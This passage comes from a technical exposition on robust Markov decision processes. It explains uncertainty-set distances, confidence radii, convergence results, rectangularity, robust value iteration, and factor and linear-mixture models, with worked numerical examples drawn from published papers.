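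The first five rows are φ-divergences, which have the form Σ p̂ · φ(p/p̂) for a convex function φ with φ(1) = 0. Only the two marked "No" rule out unseen next states, though Ou and Bi list working "only on the same support" as a limitation of φ-divergences in general. By the usual convention, which Ou and Bi also state, an unseen next state with probability q contributes q times the limit of φ(t)/t as t grows. This limit is infinite for the two rows marked "No" and finite for the other three.

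The Wasserstein distance also takes into account how far apart the states are. Moving an amount m of probability over a distance c contributes m · c, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest total that turns p̂ into p. In an inventory problem, a radius of 0.5 lets Nature shift 10% of the probability by five units of stock, or 1% by fifty units. Nature can therefore give more probability to an unseen stock level near a common one than to a distant one. This suits problems in which nearby states are similar. The planner has to define the distance between states, and a poor definition can put a dangerous state so far away that Nature can give it very little probability. If all distinct states are one unit apart, the Wasserstein distance equals total variation.

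For a finite list of states, a valid Wasserstein radius is the total-variation radius times the largest distance between any two states. For continuous quantities in m dimensions, the bound Ramani uses gives a radius that shrinks as n^(−1/m) when m is at least 3. Halving the radius takes 8 times as much data in three dimensions and 64 times as much in six. The bound contains constants that depend on the tails of the unknown distribution, so a planner cannot compute the radius from counts alone.

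Even among simple distances, none is best for every problem. Russel, Behzadian and Petrik (2019), in *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, compared the L1 distance with the L∞ distance, the largest change in any single probability. In the 100-state case with 1,000 records, the L1 set lets the probability of one bad next state rise by 0.20, while the L∞ set allows only 0.085. But the L∞ set lets many probabilities change by that much at once, which lowers the guaranteed return when values differ across many states. At 95% confidence, the L1 set gave the higher guaranteed return in an inventory problem (184 against 124). The L∞ set did far better in the cart-pole task (22.9 against 3.5).

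### Pairs and transitions with no records

If n(s,a) is zero, the frequencies are undefined and the radius formula divides by zero. The consistent choice is to let the set at that pair contain every distribution. *Posterior Sampling for Continuing Environments* likewise notes that its error bounds hold trivially there. In a program, one can pick any distribution as the centre and replace n by 1 in the formula. With two or more states, the radius is then above 2, so the set contains every distribution whatever the centre. Nature can then send the process from such a pair directly to the worst state, which gives the planner a strong reason to avoid that pair.

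A planner might instead fill the gap with a uniform distribution and a small radius, or copy the frequencies of a similar action. Either choice may be sensible, but the confidence level then depends on an assumption that the data do not support.

For pairs with some records, forbidding every transition that does not appear in the data can shrink the set considerably, but the derivation of the radius does not justify doing this. If 40 records at a pair in the 100-state case contain four different next states, replacing 2^100 by 2^4 cuts the radius from 1.98 to 0.77, and Nature can no longer use the other 96 states. However, the derivation does not account for choosing the list of possible states after looking at the data, which the version with known successors avoids. The resulting set also excludes transitions that are possible but have not been observed, as does a set based on the Kullback–Leibler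 divergence.

The data contain some evidence about how risky the shortcut is. The Good–Turing estimator estimates the total probability of all unseen outcomes as the share of records whose outcome occurred exactly once. If 6 of 50 transitions led to states that appear only once, states absent from the data probably have a total probability of about 12%, and forbidding them would be a serious mistake. A low estimate is weaker evidence that the shortcut is safe. In the treatment example, all 50 records are recoveries, so the estimate is zero even though the true complication rate is 1%.

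Cohen, Kontorovich and Wolfer offer a safer way to benefit from concentrated data. They bound the total-variation error using only the observed frequencies, even when the number of possible outcomes is unlimited. Their bound depends on the half-norm of the empirical distribution, which is the square of the sum of the square roots of its frequencies. The half-norm is 1 when all records show the same next state and k when they are spread evenly over k states. The radius can therefore be small at state-action pairs with few distinct observed next states, while the set still includes distributions that give unseen states positive probability.

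### Convergence as data grow

With the L1 radius, the set at a state-action pair shrinks to a single distribution as n(s,a) grows, since the radius is proportional to 1/√n. Ramani's convergence theorems, published in March 2026, describe the consequences of such shrinkage for a broad range of distances, but with a slightly different arrangement of data. The next state is a known function F(s,a,w) of the state, the action and a random disturbance w, such as the week's demand in an inventory problem. The planner builds one uncertainty set for the distribution of w from N independent samples, so each sample helps at every state and action.

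The convergence to the optimal value mentioned earlier, for a radius that goes to zero as N grows, happens with probability 1 under three conditions:

- The function F and the rewards are continuous and the rewards are bounded. The available actions form a compact set (roughly, closed and bounded) that varies continuously with the state.
- The uncertainty sets are compact too.
- The distance is strong enough that when it goes to zero, the expected value of every bounded continuous function converges.

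All the distances Ramani lists, including total variation, Kullback–Leibler, chi-squared and Wasserstein, meet the third condition. None of the three conditions requires the set to contain the true distribution. A radius of zero also satisfies the theorems' conditions, so planning on the empirical model converges too. Convergence is therefore a weak reason to prefer one set over another, or even to use a robust method. A Kullback–Leibler set that leaves out a rare complication after 50 records still converges, because the complication eventually appears in the data.

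A valid lower bound at a finite sample size still depends on the set containing the true transition probabilities. Ramani shows that with enough samples, and a radius neither too small nor too large, the robust policy is within any chosen margin of optimal and its robust value is a valid lower bound, both with the chosen confidence.

Bounding the rate of convergence requires stronger conditions. A small change in the state or the disturbance must change the reward and the next state at most proportionally, and the proportionality factor L for the next state must satisfy γL < 1. With γ = 0.9, the distance between two nearby states can grow by at most about 11% per period. The policy's loss is then at most a constant times the radius for total variation and Wasserstein sets, and a constant times the square root of the radius for Kullback–Leibler and chi-squared sets. The constant grows as 1/(1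 − γ)² as γ approaches 1.

In a 2023 thesis, *Robust Markov decision processes with data-driven, distance-based ambiguity sets*, Ramani had proved similar results for finite problems in which each state-action pair has its own set built from observed transitions. These results require no continuity conditions on the problem. Convergence and the finite-sample bound both hold for several distances, including total variation, Burg, Hellinger and Wasserstein.

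A bound on the robust policy's loss gives an idea of how much data is needed. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and every pair has an L1 radius of at most r. If the set contains the true kernel, the L1 distance between the true kernel and the worst kernel in the set is at most 2r at each pair. This difference changes the expected value of the next state by at most r/(1 − γ), and summing the discounted effect over all periods bounds the loss by γr/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 and r = 0.1, the bound is 9, almost as large as the highest possible return of 10. Reducing it to 1 in the 100-state case would take about 1.3 million records per pair. Actual losses are usually much smaller, because the bound assumes the largest possible error in every period.

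All of this requires the count at each relevant state-action pair to grow without limit. In Ramani's inventory setting this happens automatically, because each week's demand is informative whatever the planner ordered. In a dataset of state transitions, it depends on the behaviour policy. If that policy never takes action a in state s, n(s,a) stays at zero and the radius stays at its maximum however long the recording continues. If the optimal policy takes that action there, the robust policy may never converge to the optimal one.

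## Rectangularity and why it makes the problem solvable

Given an uncertainty set, the planner must still find the policy with the best worst case. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are about 10⁶⁰ deterministic policies, each with its own minimum over infinitely many kernels, so the planner cannot try them all. The sets built from counts avoid this difficulty because each state-action pair has its own radius and no condition links one pair to another. Sets with this independence are called rectangular, and a method much like the one for ordinary MDPs solves robust MDPs that use them.

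### Product sets

An uncertainty set U is (s,a)-rectangular if it is a Cartesian product

U = × U(s,a), taken over all state-action pairs,

where each U(s,a) is a set of distributions over next states. Nature picks one distribution from each U(s,a), and every combination of picks is a kernel in U. The set is s-rectangular if

U = × U(s), taken over all states,

where each member of U(s) gives a distribution for every action available in s. Nature's choice in one state still leaves its choices in other states open, but U(s) may link the actions within a state. Every (s,a)-rectangular set is also s-rectangular.

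For a two-state example, take a machine that is either running or broken. It pays 1 in each period that it starts running and 0 otherwise. In both states the planner hires one of two mechanics. According to the records, each mechanic keeps a running machine running 70% of the time and gets a broken one running 50% of the time. Here are three possible uncertainty sets:

- **(s,a)-rectangular:** each of the four probabilities can be up to 0.1 from its recorded frequency, whatever the other three are.
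- **s-rectangular only:** in each state, the errors for the two mechanics add up to at most 0.1. If the first mechanic's probability is off by 0.1, the second's must be exactly right.
- **Not rectangular:** the machine contains a part of unknown sturdiness θ, between −0.1 and 0.1. A sturdy part breaks less often but is harder to replace, so a running machine keeps running with probability 0.7 + θ and a broken one recovers with probability 0.5 − θ.

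Grand-Clément gives a quick check for s-rectangularity. No uncertain parameter may appear in the transitions out of two different states, and no constraint may link those transitions. The third set fails because θ appears in both states. Equivalently, a set is s-rectangular if taking the transitions out of some states from one kernel in the set, and the rest from another, always produces a kernel in the set. In the third set, a 60% chance of staying in operation and a 40% chance of recovery are each possible, but not together. The check for (s,a)-rectangularity is the same, with state-action pairs in place of states.

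### Nature as a second planner

Suppose the planner fixes a policy π that depends only on the current state. Nature's problem of choosing a kernel to minimise the planner's return is then itself an MDP with the same states. Nature's action in state s is a member of U(s), that is, one transition distribution for each of the planner's actions. Its reward is the planner's expected reward with the sign reversed. The next state is drawn from the average of the chosen distributions, weighted by the probabilities with which π takes each action.

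A policy for Nature assigns a member of U(s) to every state. If U is s-rectangular, every such assignment is a kernel in U, so Nature can minimise in each state separately and combine the results. The planner has the same freedom in an ordinary MDP, where its action in one state does not restrict its actions elsewhere. The robust value of π therefore satisfies a Bellman equation with a minimum in place of the maximum:

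V_π(s) = min over P in U(s) of Σ π(a | s) · P(s′ | s,a) · ( r(s,a,s′) + γV_π(s′) ), where the sum is over actions a and next states s′.

Solving it also yields a single kernel that is the worst for π from every starting state at once.

With the sturdiness parameter θ, minimising separately in each state gives too low a value, because it uses a low θ while the machine is running and a high θ while it is broken, although θ must be the same in both states. With γ = 0.9 and a running machine at the start, separate minimisation gives a value of 5.61, but the lowest value that any single θ can produce is 6.40.

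### The robust Bellman equation

To find the best policy, the planner adds a maximum over its own choices. For an (s,a)-rectangular set the result is

V(s) = max over a of min over p in U(s,a) of Σ p(s′) · ( r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) ), where the sum runs over next states s′.

The argument splits the return into the first transition and everything after it. Nature's choice of distribution at (s,a) does not restrict its choices elsewhere, so it can hold the planner to V(s′) from each next state s′ and pick the distribution at (s,a) that minimises the expected return. If the process later revisits (s,a), Nature has to use the same distribution again, but it faces the same minimisation there and would make the same choice anyway.

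The equation has exactly one solution, for the same reason as in an ordinary MDP. Suppose two guesses for V differ by at most c in every state. For any fixed action and distribution, the right-hand sides then differ by at most γc. Taking a minimum over distributions and a maximum over actions cannot widen this gap. Each application of the right-hand side therefore multiplies the largest error by at most γ, which gives robust value iteration:

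1. Start with any guess for V, such as zero in every state.
2. For each state-action pair, find the minimum over U(s,a) using the current V, and call it Q(s,a).
3. Replace V(s) with the largest Q(s,a) in each state.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no state's value changes by more than ε(1 − γ).

By then V is within ε of the solution. Taking the action with the largest Q(s,a) in each state gives a policy whose robust value is at most 2γε/(1 − γ) below the best possible, or 18ε when γ = 0.9.

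For the machine with the (s,a)-rectangular set, the value of the running state starts at 0, rises to 1, 1.54 and 1.96 in the first three passes, and converges to 5.61. Planning on the recorded frequencies would give 6.71. The upper bound in Grand-Clément's notes is 70 passes for ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, if the first pass changes no value by more than 1. With γ = 0.995, it rises to 1,981.

The contraction argument does not depend on rectangularity, so the same iteration converges on any compact set, with no warning if the answer is wrong. For the machine with the sturdiness parameter, it would give 5.61, because the iteration replaces the set with the smallest rectangular set that contains it. This is still a valid lower bound, but it is lower than necessary, as the next section discusses.

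### When randomising helps

In an (s,a)-rectangular problem, the planner gains nothing by randomising. Each action has its own worst-case value Q(s,a), and mixing actions gives an average of these values, which cannot exceed the largest. There is always an optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state.

With an s-rectangular set, the planner may have to randomise. The Bellman equation becomes

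V(s) = max over d of min over P in U(s) of Σ d(a) · P(s′ | s,a) · ( r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) ),

where d is a probability distribution over actions and the sum runs over actions and next states. Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, in *Partial Policy Iteration for L1-Robust Markov Decision Processes*, explain the difference by what Nature knows when it moves. In the (s,a)-rectangular case, it sees the action before choosing the distribution. In the s-rectangular case, it knows the state and the policy but not which action the policy will draw.

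In the machine example with errors that add up to 0.1, if the planner always hires the same mechanic, Nature can apply the whole error to that mechanic. The guaranteed value is then 5.61, the same as with the (s,a)-rectangular set. If the planner picks a mechanic at random each period, Nature can lower the average success rate by at most 0.05, so the guaranteed value rises to 6.16.

The gain can be much larger. In an example from Grand-Clément with γ = ½, one action succeeds with probability p and earns a total of 1 if it does, while the other succeeds with probability 1 − p and earns 2. If an action fails, the process stays in the same state. When p can be anything from 0 to 1, Nature can make either action fail forever, so every deterministic policy has a robust value of zero. Taking the first action with probability √3 − 1, or about 73%, guarantees a value of about 0.85. Since this probability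 is irrational, a computer can only approximate the optimal policy.

Grand-Clément points out that randomised policies may also be hard to explain to practitioners, for example when the actions are medical treatments, because these policies leave part of the decision to a random number generator.

### Convexity and changes over time

A set is convex if it contains every weighted average of its members. For s-rectangular sets, a stationary policy is guaranteed to be optimal only if U is compact and convex, because a planner may be able to learn which kernel it faces.

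In a version of the three-state example with a start, a good and a bad state, one of two actions always succeeds and the other always fails, but the planner doesn't know which, so U contains just two kernels. It is s-rectangular, because only the start state is uncertain, but it is not convex. With γ = 0.9, the best stationary policy picks an action at random each time and has a robust value of 2.37. A policy with memory can pick at random once, see what happens and take the successful action from then on, which gives it a robust value of 4.29.

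Adding all weighted averages of the two kernels makes the set convex. Nature can then make both actions succeed half the time, so there is nothing to learn and every policy gets 2.37. The Bellman equation gives 2.37 for both sets. For the two-kernel set, this is the best a stationary policy can do, but a non-stationary policy can do better.

This problem does not affect sets that contain all distributions within some distance of the observed frequencies, because they are convex for every distance measure in the earlier table. An (s,a)-rectangular set does not need to be convex, because nature's best choice for each action is the same however often the policy takes that action, so nature gains nothing from averaging.

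When U is compact and s-rectangular, and also convex or (s,a)-rectangular, the order of play does not affect the value. U then contains a kernel P* such that the robust policy is optimal for the ordinary MDP with kernel P*. Robust planning therefore amounts to ordinary planning with a pessimistic kernel, though finding that kernel requires solving the robust problem. In the machine example with a shared error, P* lowers both mechanics' success rates by 0.05. The mechanics are then equally good, so choosing at random is optimal.

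In the formulation so far, the planner can react to events but Nature must keep one kernel forever. With these rectangular sets, letting Nature change the kernel from period to period would not lower the robust value, because Nature faces an ordinary MDP against the planner's stationary optimal policy, and a stationary choice is optimal there too. The lower bound therefore also holds if the real kernel changes within U after deployment, but it does not cover drift in the recorded data.

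For other sets, the assumption about time matters a lot. If the machine's sturdiness could change each period after Nature sees the state, the worst case would fall from 6.40 to 5.61. In the example with two kernels, allowing the kernel to switch between periods would make the planner's memory useless and reduce the value from 4.29 to 2.37.

### What goes wrong without rectangularity

For a general uncertainty set, even finding the robust value of a single fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every instance in time that grows only polynomially with its size. Grand-Clément proves this hardness by adapting a proof from Joel Goh and coauthors, which turns a well-known hard problem into the evaluation of a policy.

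The hard problem is to decide whether a network of n points joined by one-way links has a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip that visits every point exactly once. In the corresponding robust MDP, each point is a state with only one action, and the reward is 1 at the starting point and 0 elsewhere. U contains every kernel that uses only the existing links and in which the probabilities of moving into each state add up to 1. Because the last condition jointly constrains the transitions out of different states, U is not rectangular, although it is convex and defined by simple linear constraints.

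Nature minimizes the discounted reward by making the process return to the start as rarely as possible. Under any kernel in U, the average time between returns is at most n periods. Varying the length of the trips around a given average only raises the discounted reward, because an early return adds more than an equally late one takes away. The policy's discounted reward is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ), and it equals this bound only if every trip takes exactly n periods, which is possible exactly when a Hamiltonian cycle exists. With four points and γ = 0.9, the bound is 2.91, and there is a Hamiltonian cycle exactly when the robust value equals this bound. A fast method for evaluating policies on general uncertainty sets would thus solve the Hamiltonian-cycle problem.

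Without rectangularity, there may also be no policy that is optimal for every starting distribution. A simplified version of another example from Grand-Clément has two states and lasts one period. In the first state, the planner receives 1 with probability 1 − p whatever it does. In the second, it can take a safe action worth 0 or a gamble that wins 1 with probability p and loses 1 otherwise. Nature picks a single p between 0 and 1 for both states.

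If the process always starts in the second state, the worst p for the gamble is 0, so the planner should play safe. If it starts in either state with equal probability, always playing safe guarantees nothing, because the worst p is then 1. Gambling half the time in the second state guarantees 0.25. A high p hurts the planner in the first state but helps the gamble in the second, so gambling hedges against a high p. Although the planner sees the state before acting, the best action in the second state still depends on how likely the process was to start in the first.

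Grand-Clément also proves that rectangularity is close to the weakest condition that avoids these problems. The robust Bellman equation gives the correct value for all rewards, starting distributions and discount factors only if the convex hull of the uncertainty set is s-rectangular. For compact convex sets in problems with at least two states and two actions, a policy that is optimal from every starting distribution exists for all rewards and discount factors only if the set is s-rectangular. These theorems concern all rewards, so other sets may still work for a restricted class of rewards.

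### Finding the worst distribution by sorting

Each pass of robust value iteration requires a minimum over U(s,a) for every state-action pair. With the L1 distance, the planner can find this minimum by sorting the next states by their scores, z(s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γV(s′). Nature minimizes the expected score by moving probability from the highest-scoring states to the lowest-scoring one. As before, it can move a total probability of at most r/2 when the radius is r.

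Ho and colleagues illustrate this with four next states scored 4, 3, 2 and 1. The table follows their example and adds the expected scores.

| Radius | Score 4 | Score 3 | Score 2 | Score 1 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.6 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

The first 0.4 of radius lowers the expected score by 0.6, while the last 0.8 lowers it by only 0.4. Nature uses the most damaging moves first, so as the radius grows, the expected score falls in straight segments that become less steep.

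Sorting S next states takes time proportional to S log S. If rewards do not depend on the next state, the order is the same for every pair, so one sort per pass is enough. Some L1 sets weight the states differently, so that an error in one state's probability uses up more of the radius than an equal error in another's. A single sort is then not enough, because a state may gain probability at a small radius and lose it at a larger one. Ho and colleagues handle this case by gradually increasing the radius from zero and tracking which two states exchange probability. Their method takes time of order S² log S in the worst case, compared with S^4.5 for a general linear-programming method.

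### Faster methods for s-rectangular sets

If the actions in a state share one error budget κ, Nature must also divide it among them. Ho and colleagues pick a target value u and compute, for each action, the smallest radius that would push its expected score down to u. If these radii add up to no more than κ, Nature can hold the planner to u, and the method tries a lower target. Otherwise it tries a higher one. Each step halves the remaining interval, so the search quickly converges to the lowest value Nature can force.

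Suppose two actions have expected scores of 5 and 4, each unit of radius lowers either score by 2, and κ is 1. Nature can lower both scores to 3.5 by allocating a radius of 0.75 to the first action and 0.25 to the second. The planner can guarantee 3.5 by taking each action half the time, whereas always taking the first would guarantee only 3. In general, the planner mixes actions with probabilities inversely proportional to how fast Nature can lower their scores, so that Nature gains equally from adding radius to any action in the mix.

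Value iteration still needs many passes when γ is close to 1. Partial policy iteration needs fewer because it alternates between improving the policy with one pass of the robust Bellman equation and estimating the new policy's robust value by approximately solving Nature's MDP. If the permitted error in this estimate shrinks faster than the discount factor from one round to the next, the method converges at least as fast as the usual guarantee for value iteration. Several natural variants cycle forever on some problems. Ho and colleagues note that the convergence guarantees of the early methods by Satia and Lave and by White and Eldeib are in doubt for this reason.

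In an inventory problem with 500 states and unweighted L1 sets, 200 passes with a leading commercial solver took 583 seconds for the (s,a)-rectangular set and 1,716 seconds for the s-rectangular one. The specialised methods took 0.36 and 19.65 seconds. Partial policy iteration reduced the time for a full solution with weighted (s,a)-rectangular sets from 141 seconds to 2.1. The gain was much smaller in some other problems, and an older method by Kaufman and Schaefer was faster in two of them. These tests used the earlier shortcut of forbidding every transition with an estimated probability of zero, so they measure only the methods' speed.

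*Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026), a newer paper by the same team, extends the target-value idea to other distances. For each action, its method considers the distributions whose expected score does not exceed the target and looks for the one closest to the empirical distribution. The table shows how the computation for one pass over all states grows with the number of states S and actions A, omitting logarithmic factors that depend on the required accuracy.

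| Problem | Cost of one pass |
|---|---|
| Ordinary MDP | AS² |
| Weighted L1 | AS² log S |
| Weighted L2 (Euclidean distance) | AS³ |
| Kullback–Leibler or Burg | AS² log A |

The best earlier method for weighted L1 sets took AS³ log S time per pass, so the new method removes a factor of S. Except in the L2 case, robustness now increases the time per pass by only logarithmic factors.

Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, use a form of policy gradient, which improves a policy by small changes to its action probabilities. For sets defined by a norm, such as L1, they replace the minimisation with a formula, so each update takes about as much computation as in an ordinary MDP. For an (s,a)-rectangular L1 set of radius r, the formula is the expected score minus r/2 times the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

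The formula is fast because it ignores the rule that probabilities cannot be negative. In the example with four next states, it gives the correct value of 2.0 at a radius of 0.4, but at a radius of 1.0 it gives 1.1 instead of 1.4. At 1.8 it gives −0.1, which is impossible because no next state scores below 1. To produce that value, Nature would have to take a probability of 0.9 from a state that has only 0.2. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their sets can include absurd models and make policies needlessly conservative. The formula is exact only while the highest-scoring next state has an estimated probability of at least r/2. In the earlier 100-state case with 40 records at a pair, the radius is 1.98, so that state would need an estimated probability of at least 0.99.

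## What rectangularity costs, and sets that link states

A rectangular set lets Nature choose the worst distribution in each state regardless of its choices in other states. The set therefore contains kernels that combine the worst distributions from every state, and the robust value is the value under such a kernel. This can be too pessimistic. If a single cause governs many transitions, some of these combinations may be impossible. If the errors in different states are unrelated, they are very unlikely to all be as harmful as possible.

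To illustrate the second problem, suppose a project has to pass ten stages. According to the records, each stage succeeds 95% of the time, but any of the true rates could be as low as 85%. A rectangular set allows all ten rates to be 85% at once, which gives the project a 20% chance of finishing instead of 60%. If each rate independently has a 5% chance of being that low, the chance that all ten are is about one in ten trillion.

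### A parameter shared by two states

The one-period example from Grand-Clément in the previous section illustrates the first problem. One parameter p sets both the chance 1 − p of a reward in the first state and the chance p of winning the gamble in the second. If the process is equally likely to start in either state, and the planner gambles with probability g and otherwise plays safe, its expected return is

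½(1 − p) + ½g(2p − 1).

With g = ½, the terms in p cancel, so the planner gets ¼ whatever p is. No other value of g guarantees as much.

If each state instead has its own parameter, the set is s-rectangular. Nature then sets p to 1 in the first state, so that it yields no reward, and to 0 in the second, where the gamble always loses. The planner can do no better than play safe, and its guaranteed return is 0. So if the two states do share p, the rectangular set also leads to a worse policy.

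The link matters here because different values of p are worst in the two states. If the same value were worst in both, Nature would gain nothing from choosing p separately for each state. In the earlier example of a machine with a part of unknown sturdiness θ, the link raises the robust value from 5.61 to 6.40 because a sturdy part breaks less often but is harder to replace. If a sturdy part were also easier to replace, so that the two probabilities were 0.7 + θ and 0.5 + θ, the lowest θ would be worst in both states. The robust value would then be 5.61 with or without the link.

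### Learning during deployment

A planner may also be able to find out which kernel it faces. In Grand-Clément's three-state example with two possible kernels, the best stationary policy guarantees 2.37 at γ = 0.9, while a policy that learns from its first, random choice guarantees

γ · ( ½ + γ²/(1 − γ²) ) ≈ 4.29.

A planner who knew the right action from the beginning would get 4.74, so the initial ignorance costs only 0.45.

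This set is s-rectangular but not convex, and memory stops helping once the set also includes the averages of the two kernels. Robust value iteration gives 2.37 with or without the averages, because it minimises a linear function in each state, and adding averages to a set never lowers a linear function's minimum. Sets built from distances are convex, so if such a set is also rectangular, a planner that maximises the robust value has no reason to use what it observes after deployment.

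If a set links states, learning can help even when the set is convex. In another example from Grand-Clément, there are two states, and the next state is state 1 with probability p, whatever the current state and action. The unknown p can be anything from 0 to 1. In each period the planner bets on whether the process will stay in its current state or move. The reward for a bet on staying is 0 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and for a bet on moving it is 1 or −1. The best stationary policy bets on staying two-thirds of the time and loses ⅓ per period on average, or 3.33 in total at γ = 0.9. A better policy does this for two periods, then assumes that the first state the process moved into is the more common one and bets accordingly forever. Its worst-case loss is 2.66. An observation in one state is useful in the other because both share the same p.

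The drawback is that an optimal policy may depend on the entire history. Discounting makes late rewards small, so a policy can eventually stop using its memory and still come within any chosen margin of the optimum. But the smaller the margin, the longer it must use its memory.

### Limiting the number of deviations

One way to exclude kernels that are at their worst in every state at once is to limit how often the transition probabilities may differ from their estimates. Mannor, Mebel and Xu developed this idea under the name "lightning does not strike twice". In the ten-stage project, if at most two stages can have a success rate of 85%, the worst-case chance of finishing is 48% instead of 20%.

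As Grand-Clément explains, adding a counter to the state makes this problem solvable. If Nature may deviate at most m times, the enlarged state is (s, j), where j is the number of deviations so far. While j is below m, Nature can either use the estimated distribution and leave j unchanged, or choose another distribution and raise j by one. Once j reaches m, Nature must use the estimated distribution. Since the counter records everything that links the periods, the enlarged problem is (s,a)-rectangular and robust value iteration solves it. This takes more computation because the enlarged state space contains m + 1 copies of the original. The policy also depends on j, so the decision maker can take more risks after Nature has used up its deviations.

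Mannor, Mebel and Xu generalised this in a 2016 paper to k-rectangular sets, for problems with a finite horizon in which the process visits each state at most once. Nature's past choices may restrict its future ones, but the options left for any group of remaining states must form one of at most k sets. An s-rectangular set has k = 1, because past choices don't restrict later ones. A limit of m deviations gives k = m + 1. The planner again adds a variable to the state, this time to track which of the k sets applies.

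Both versions assume that the planner can observe Nature's choices. Grand-Clément questions this because a real planner sees only the next state and usually cannot tell which distribution produced it, though the planner can rule out the estimated distribution if that state was impossible under it.

A limit on the number of deviations also describes estimation error poorly. It requires the true distribution to equal the estimate almost everywhere, but frequencies from a finite dataset are nearly always slightly wrong, so the set would almost certainly exclude the true kernel. Such a limit is better suited to a well-known environment with rare disturbances.

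### Factor models

Goyal and Grand-Clement (2018), in *Robust Markov Decision Process*, link states through shared factors. They argue that rectangular sets are too conservative in medicine, for example, where a patient's genetics can influence the transitions from every state of health. In their model, each factor w is a distribution over next states, and the distribution at each state-action pair is a weighted average of r factors:

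P(s′ | s,a) = Σ u_i(s,a) · w_i(s′), with the sum running over i from 1 to r.

The weights u_i(s,a) are fixed and known. Nature chooses each factor from its own set, independently of the others. Changing one factor changes the transitions at every state-action pair where its weight is positive, so the resulting set of kernels is generally not rectangular.

If rewards do not depend on the next state, a form of robust value iteration solves the problem. Each pass finds the worst version of each factor and then the best action in each state, so it needs r minimisations instead of one for every state-action pair. A general-purpose solver does these r minimisations in time of order rS³. There is always a deterministic optimal policy.

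The planner first has to find the factors and weights. Goyal and Grand-Clement did this by factorising an estimated kernel with a method that finds only local optima. They used 12 factors for the 20 state-action pairs of a machine-replacement problem. In a healthcare problem, they used 8 factors for the 15 pairs in which the patient is alive.

The experiments compare the factor set with an s-rectangular set. The table shows the results when any entry of a factor, or any transition probability in the s-rectangular set, can be off by up to 0.09. Returns are scaled so that the ordinary optimal policy's return under the estimated kernel is 100.

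| Return | Machine, factor set | Machine, s-rectangular | Healthcare, factor set | Healthcare, s-rectangular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy, worst case | 90.04 | 85.46 | 35.63 | 31.51 |
| Robust policy, worst case | 90.04 | 86.62 | 36.56 | 38.69 |
| Robust policy, estimated kernel | 100.00 | 97.81 | 92.92 | 89.56 |
| Robust policy, average over random kernels | 97.55 | 95.79 | 73.77 | 64.94 |

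Goyal and Grand-Clement conclude that the factor set is less conservative. Its robust policies do better under the estimated kernel and on average over 10,000 random kernels. In the machine problem, however, the factor set's robust policy is identical to the ordinary optimal policy. In the healthcare problem, the s-rectangular set gives the higher guarantee for its own robust policy, 38.69 against 36.56.

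The two sets also differ in size, which makes the comparison hard to interpret, because a smaller set gives a better worst case whether or not it links states. The factor set limits the L1 distance at each state-action pair to 0.09√S. The s-rectangular set limits the total across all actions in a state to 0.09√(SA), and Nature can use all of it on one action. Against a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, the s-rectangular limit is 41% larger in the machine problem and 73% larger in the healthcare problem.

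Later theory implies that the links between states made no difference in these experiments. Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, studied the smallest (s,a)-rectangular set that contains a given factor set. This larger set lets a factor take different forms at different state-action pairs. They proved that when rewards do not depend on the next state, every stationary policy has the same robust value over both sets.

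This is because Nature chooses each factor to lead to low-value states, and the value of a next state does not depend on where the process came from. The same version of a factor is therefore worst at every pair that uses it, so Nature gains nothing by varying it between pairs. The machine whose sturdy part is better in both states is a similar case. In Goyal and Grand-Clement's experiments, rewards depend only on the state and action, so the theorem applies, and any advantage of the factor set must come from which distributions it allows at each pair.

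If rewards depend on the next state, linking states through factors can matter, but it makes the problem hard. The bets on staying or moving have a single factor, and their best policy needs memory. Grand-Clément proves that even evaluating a fixed policy is NP-hard in general with one factor. Grand-Clément and colleagues conclude that factor models can still be useful for describing uncertainty, but that those solvable by dynamic programming lead to the same assessment of policies as rectangular sets.

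### Linear mixtures

Liu and Xu (2025), in *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes*, treat the component distributions as known and the weights as uncertain:

P(s′ | s,a) = Σ θ_i · φ_i(s′ | s,a), with the sum running over d components.

The components φ_i might come from d simulators or describe d types of patient. The data provide an estimate of the weights θ, and the uncertainty set allows all weights within some distance of that estimate. The set excludes many distributions that an ordinary ball around the estimated kernel would include. In an example with three possible next states and two components, the set at a state-action pair is a line segment, while the smallest total-variation ball that contains it is two-dimensional.

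Liu and Xu's set allows different weights at each pair, although the true weights are the same everywhere, so it is (s,a)-rectangular and loses the link between pairs. Suppose an estimated half of all patients are type 1, but the true share could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Treatment A cures 90% of type 1 and 30% of type 2, while treatment B cures 40% and 80%. The worst-case cure rates are 54% for A and 56% for B, so a planner using Liu and Xu's set would choose B and guarantee 56%. But a higher share of type 1 raises A's cure rate and lowers B's. Giving A to a random 40% of patients and B to the rest cures 60% of all patients, whatever the share.

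The main benefit of the mixture is that every record helps to estimate the same d weights. With total variation as the distance, Liu and Xu show that the learned policy falls short of the best robust policy by at most an amount of order dH²C/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. Here K is the number of recorded episodes, H is their length and C measures coverage. The number of states does not appear in the bound. Halving the bound requires four times as many episodes. If episodes become twice as long, keeping the bound the same requires sixteen times as many. With the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with H.

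These bounds hold for an algorithm that is computationally intractable because it assumes exact solutions to certain planning subproblems. Liu and Xu therefore give two practical versions that use estimates instead. The components must also be correct, because the set excludes every distribution that is not a mixture of them.

### A single error budget for the whole dataset

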